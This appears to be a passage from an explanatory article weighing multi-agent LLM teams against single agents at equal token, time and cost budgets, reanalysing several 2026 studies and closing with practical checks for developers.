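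### How many single answers a debate costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers use as many tokens as one debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds. Each call has a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the other K − 1 agents' latest answers. The debate then costs as much as k separate answers, where

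k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r and r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is ½. Five agents debating for two rounds then cost

k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × ½ = 20

Half of this total comes from the agents' own ten calls and half from reading each other's answers. If the prompt is ten times as long as the answer, the total is only about 12. Four rounds bring the total to 50 answers if each agent reads only the latest messages, and to 95 if it rereads the whole debate each time.

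In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, models scored 67.0% on average with one answer, 74.7% with a majority vote over five agents' first answers, and 71.5% after the five agents debated. The debate took more computation than the vote and lowered the score by 3.2 points.

If a method without communication uses no more resources than the team and does at least as well, communication had no net benefit. To show a benefit, the team has to beat a method without communication that used at least as many resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, separate samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. Two systems rarely match on all six, so researchers should decide which ones to hold equal before they see the results.

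Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons that also tested repeated sampling, a team beat a single answer from one model. The team's lead disappeared against repeated sampling in 53 of these and survived in the other 70, though repeated sampling may have used less computation than the team in some of those 70. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below sampled or budget-matched baselines.

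This is expected in theory when all the agents see the same material, because their messages can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in it. A real model may still get more out of the material by discussing it, but other uses of the same tokens might help more. Debate has a clearer advantage when each agent has different evidence.

### Five structures on six benchmarks

These results mostly concern questions that a model can answer without tools. Kim and colleagues tested agents that do use tools. The revised version of their paper compares a single agent with the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid structures in 260 configurations. They used nine models, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the tools and prompts the same. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with two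 kinds of team:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | A junior analyst's questions | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Hard-to-find facts | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
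| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On financial analysis, the score rose 28 points, from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Decentralized teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). The average change over all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, but an average is almost useless for predicting whether a team will help with a particular task.

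The trajectories suggest why the results differ so much. A single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one call and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The other two still sent messages, which used up part of the team's budget.

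On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and used its remaining turns to follow one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the team, one agent read news and regulatory material, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A lead agent combined their findings. The three could start without each other's results, whereas each step in the crafting task depends on the one before.

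#### What the teams used

Kim and colleagues measure a team's overhead in extra turns:

| Structure | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

They say that all the systems had the same budget for reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralized team. The two had almost the same success rate, so by this count the team used about three times as many tokens. The team therefore probably used more tokens than the single agent to get its gain on financial analysis.

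The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the trajectories. The failure rates in the table are 63.0% for independent teams and 53.4% for a single agent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Centralized teams probably do limit errors better, since a lead agent compares the workers' results, but the difference in finished tasks is much smaller than a reader might expect from the amplification figures.

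#### The 45% threshold

The most widely applied result is a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In this formula, the benefit of more agents is 0.040 when the single agent's score is average, and it falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation the score rises. The benefit therefore reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, or about 45%.

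The idea behind the rule is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The threshold depends on the first term, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero (its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155). The 260 results aren't independent, because they come from only six benchmarks, and correcting for this raises the second term's p-value from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The single agent's score still predicts a system's score after the corrections, but this only shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better, which would be true even without a threshold.

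Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it held in 15. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the scores have margins of error of about 20 points. The whole formula explains 37% of the variation in held-out scores, though it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations.

It did worse on three newer models, wrongly predicting that a hybrid team would be best on BrowseComp-Plus for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The results still fit the general idea of diminishing gains, since the model that scored highest alone gained the least from a team. GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

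### Equal thinking on questions without tools

Later tests controlled the budget more strictly. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens. The questions required combining several facts. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the scores were:

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Workers in sequence |
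| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

A single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate nearly disappeared at large budgets. On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points higher with debate than as an ordinary single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more, although the confidence intervals overlap.

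Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. If C is everything a single agent can read, Y is the answer, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A worker that sees only the message can't know more about the answer than an agent that sees everything. This holds for an ideal reader, however, and real models sometimes overlook what is in front of them.

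To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better than the workers in sequence, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the team ahead. Splitting a task may therefore help when the material is very confusing, but this test used one fairly small model and a budget of 1,000 tokens.

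The strongest result in favor of teams given equal computation comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on a thousand questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and estimated the processing time of each method. The model scored 64.3% when it answered each question once. With up to about 20 times as much computation, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model write answers, another layer of copies reads them all and writes improved ones, and a final copy combines the results. A single agent that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

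These leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting are small, and each score has a margin of error of almost three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also took the best of many team configurations on the same questions, which tends to favor methods with more settings to vary. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, also on MMLU-Pro but with a different model, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens. Still, the mixture of agents kept improving after voting leveled off. That could matter for models like Llama 3.1, which, unlike the models in Tran and Kiela's test, can't use extra computation to think for longer.

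### Equal budgets for agents that act

Agents with tools may gain more from a team, because a worker can find information that wasn't in the original material. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out such a gain. However, two tests from autumn 2026 favor single agents.

*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on household tasks in a text game, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Software improved each system's prompts using the same total number of model calls. The single agent then solved 75.4% of 134 new tasks and the team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the reverse happened seven times, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80).

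The team and the single agent cost the same only while the software was improving the prompts. On the new tasks, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0, so the team only tied despite making 1.8 times as many calls. The planner's advice changed the executor's next action only 14% of the time, and the critic's changed it 41% of the time. But 134 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of several points from using a team, and a small model may be unable to play three usefully different roles.

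Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a team with a single agent on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the team, a lead agent talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent typically did. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points.

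This result needs a large caveat, because the lead agent never saw the definitions of the tools it was ordering the database agent to use. Only 25% of its orders to change data were carried out exactly as written. Some named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. When Yang and Shi let the lead agent see the definitions in a small trial, the share carried out exactly as written rose to 72%, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with this change.

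They ran a useful control in which one agent wrote and reviewed a plan before each action, with the same token limit as the team. On phone-company tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent solved 36%, an ordinary single agent 34% and the team 12%. Planning and reviewing therefore didn't cause the team's lower score. But the control agent could see the tool definitions, so the test can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of hiding those definitions.

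Running out of tokens also hurt the team. Conversations that hit the limit accounted for 74% of its average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations, the team tied with the single agent in two and lost by 10 points in the third. In one of the ties, the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

The test is also evidence against the 45% threshold. A single agent scored clearly below 45% in only two combinations. The rule predicts that a team should help in those two, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. The rule was right about the ten combinations clearly above the threshold, but the simpler rule of always using one agent was right about them too.

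Customer service may be an especially bad fit for this kind of team. The customer reveals information a little at a time, so the lead agent can't divide the work in advance, and every result has to pass through the lead agent before the conversation can continue. I expect a corrected version of the team would lose by less than 28 points, but I see no evidence in the experiment that it would win.

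### What a team can offer

A team's most dependable advantage is that it can finish sooner, but most of these tests measure accuracy and not time. In the electricity example, suppose planning takes 5 minutes, each company takes 8, and combining the results takes 5. One agent needs 5 + 10 × 8 + 5 = 90 minutes. Ten workers, one per company, need 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 minutes. Adding more workers doesn't make the team faster unless it can divide the work on a single company.

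In general, if a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on n workers, the team is at most

1 / (1 − f + f/n)

times as fast as one agent. With ten workers, that is 5.3 times for f = 90% and only 1.8 times for f = 50%. Time spent on messages reduces both numbers.

Separate contexts are another advantage of teams, and they can save tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history on each of 100 turns processes about 2,000 × 100²/2 = 10 million tokens of history. Ten workers that take ten turns each process about 10 × 2,000 × 10²/2 = 1 million in total. In practice, teams usually use more tokens than a single agent because they do more work, repeat some of it and read each other's reports. A single agent can also get much of this saving by clearing its history after each company.

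A team can also search more widely than a single agent. Tran and Kiela examined questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly only when it ran as a team of workers in sequence. On these questions, the team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent. On questions that only the single agent got right, the team also considered more candidates but drifted away from the question. A wider search therefore helps most when a test or some other check can reject the wrong candidates.

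Searching for flaws in software fits this description, since an agent can often confirm a flaw by triggering it. Anthropic reports that a team of 45 agents found 266 flaws, while the comparison run found 21. The team used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. But it also searched a wider area, which may have contained more flaws, so the result can't show how the two would compare on the same code.

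### When the extra tokens pay off

If the harness can recognize a failure, it can simply retry. Suppose a single agent succeeds with probability p₁ at a cost of 1, and a team succeeds with probability p₂ at a cost of C. Retrying until one attempt succeeds costs 1/p₁ with the single agent and C/p₂ with the team, on average. The team is cheaper only if

p₂/p₁ > C

On Kim and colleagues' financial questions, the centralized team succeeded 63% of the time, 1.8 times the single agent's rate of 34.9%. If the team used three times as many tokens there too, it fails this test, because three independent attempts by the single agent would include at least one success 1 − 0.651³ ≈ 72% of the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Someone would also have to pick out the right answer, and financial questions seldom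 come with a verifier.

When retrying isn't possible, whether a team is worth using depends on the value of a correct result. Suppose a single agent costs $0.50 per task and a team costs $2. If a correct result is worth $10, the team has to raise the success rate by at least 15 percentage points to cover the extra $1.50. If it is worth $1,000, a gain of 0.15 percentage points is enough. So a team that would be too expensive for routine questions can make sense for a rare and important one, even if most of its tokens don't contribute to the result.

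Costs vary with the team's design. In Yang and Shi's tests, the team's own model calls cost 2.3 to 4.0 times as much as the single agent's. Anthropic's teams of research agents, described earlier, used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. These multiples come from different tasks and models, so they are only a rough warning, too imprecise for setting a budget.

#### Team size and choice of models

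Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine on two Gemini models. The weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, peaked at seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues also fit a formula for the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as a single agent takes. I wouldn't rely on it for large teams, because it was fitted to the averages of five structures with only a few agents each and so mixes the effect of team size with the effect of structure. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem show that a team can grow much larger when the work splits into small pieces that a program can check.

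A cheaper option is to mix strong and weak models. In centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak lead agent did better than weak workers under a strong one for all three model families, by two to five points. This suggests spending money on stronger workers before a stronger lead, at least for search. But both kinds of mixed team did worse than a team of only strong models, in some cases by more than ten points.

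### Conditions to check before adding agents

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, both advised developers to remove subagents that a task doesn't need. Developers can identify these by running the same tasks with and without each subagent. They can also check the logs to see how often an agent changes what the others do. A critic that almost never does, like the planner in the household tasks, probably adds cost with little benefit.

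Before building a team at all, a developer can check several things:

- **Whether the parts are independent.** Write the instructions for every worker before any of them starts. If one worker's instructions need another's result, those two parts belong to the same agent.
- **How much room there is to improve.** If a single agent already solves 90% of the tasks, a team can add at most 10 points. A low score leaves more room, but doesn't mean that a team will help.
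- **What the single agent's failures look like.** A team may help if the agent runs out of context or misses whole areas of a search. It is less likely to help if the agent misunderstands the task, since copies of the same model may misunderstand it too.
- **Whether the planner knows the tools.** A lead agent that writes exact tool calls needs the tool definitions. If it can't have them, it should describe the goal and let the worker choose the call.
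- **Whether something can judge the results.** Ten candidate answers are worth much more with a test that picks out the right one.
- **Whether time matters more than tokens.** A team that ties on accuracy can still be the better choice if someone is waiting for the result.

The final check is a trial on the developer's own tasks, in which the single agent gets the same budget as the team and may use it for longer thinking, retries or a vote among several answers. Twenty tasks are too few for this trial. If the two systems' outcomes differ on 30% of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 24 percentage points with 20 tasks. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 115 tasks.
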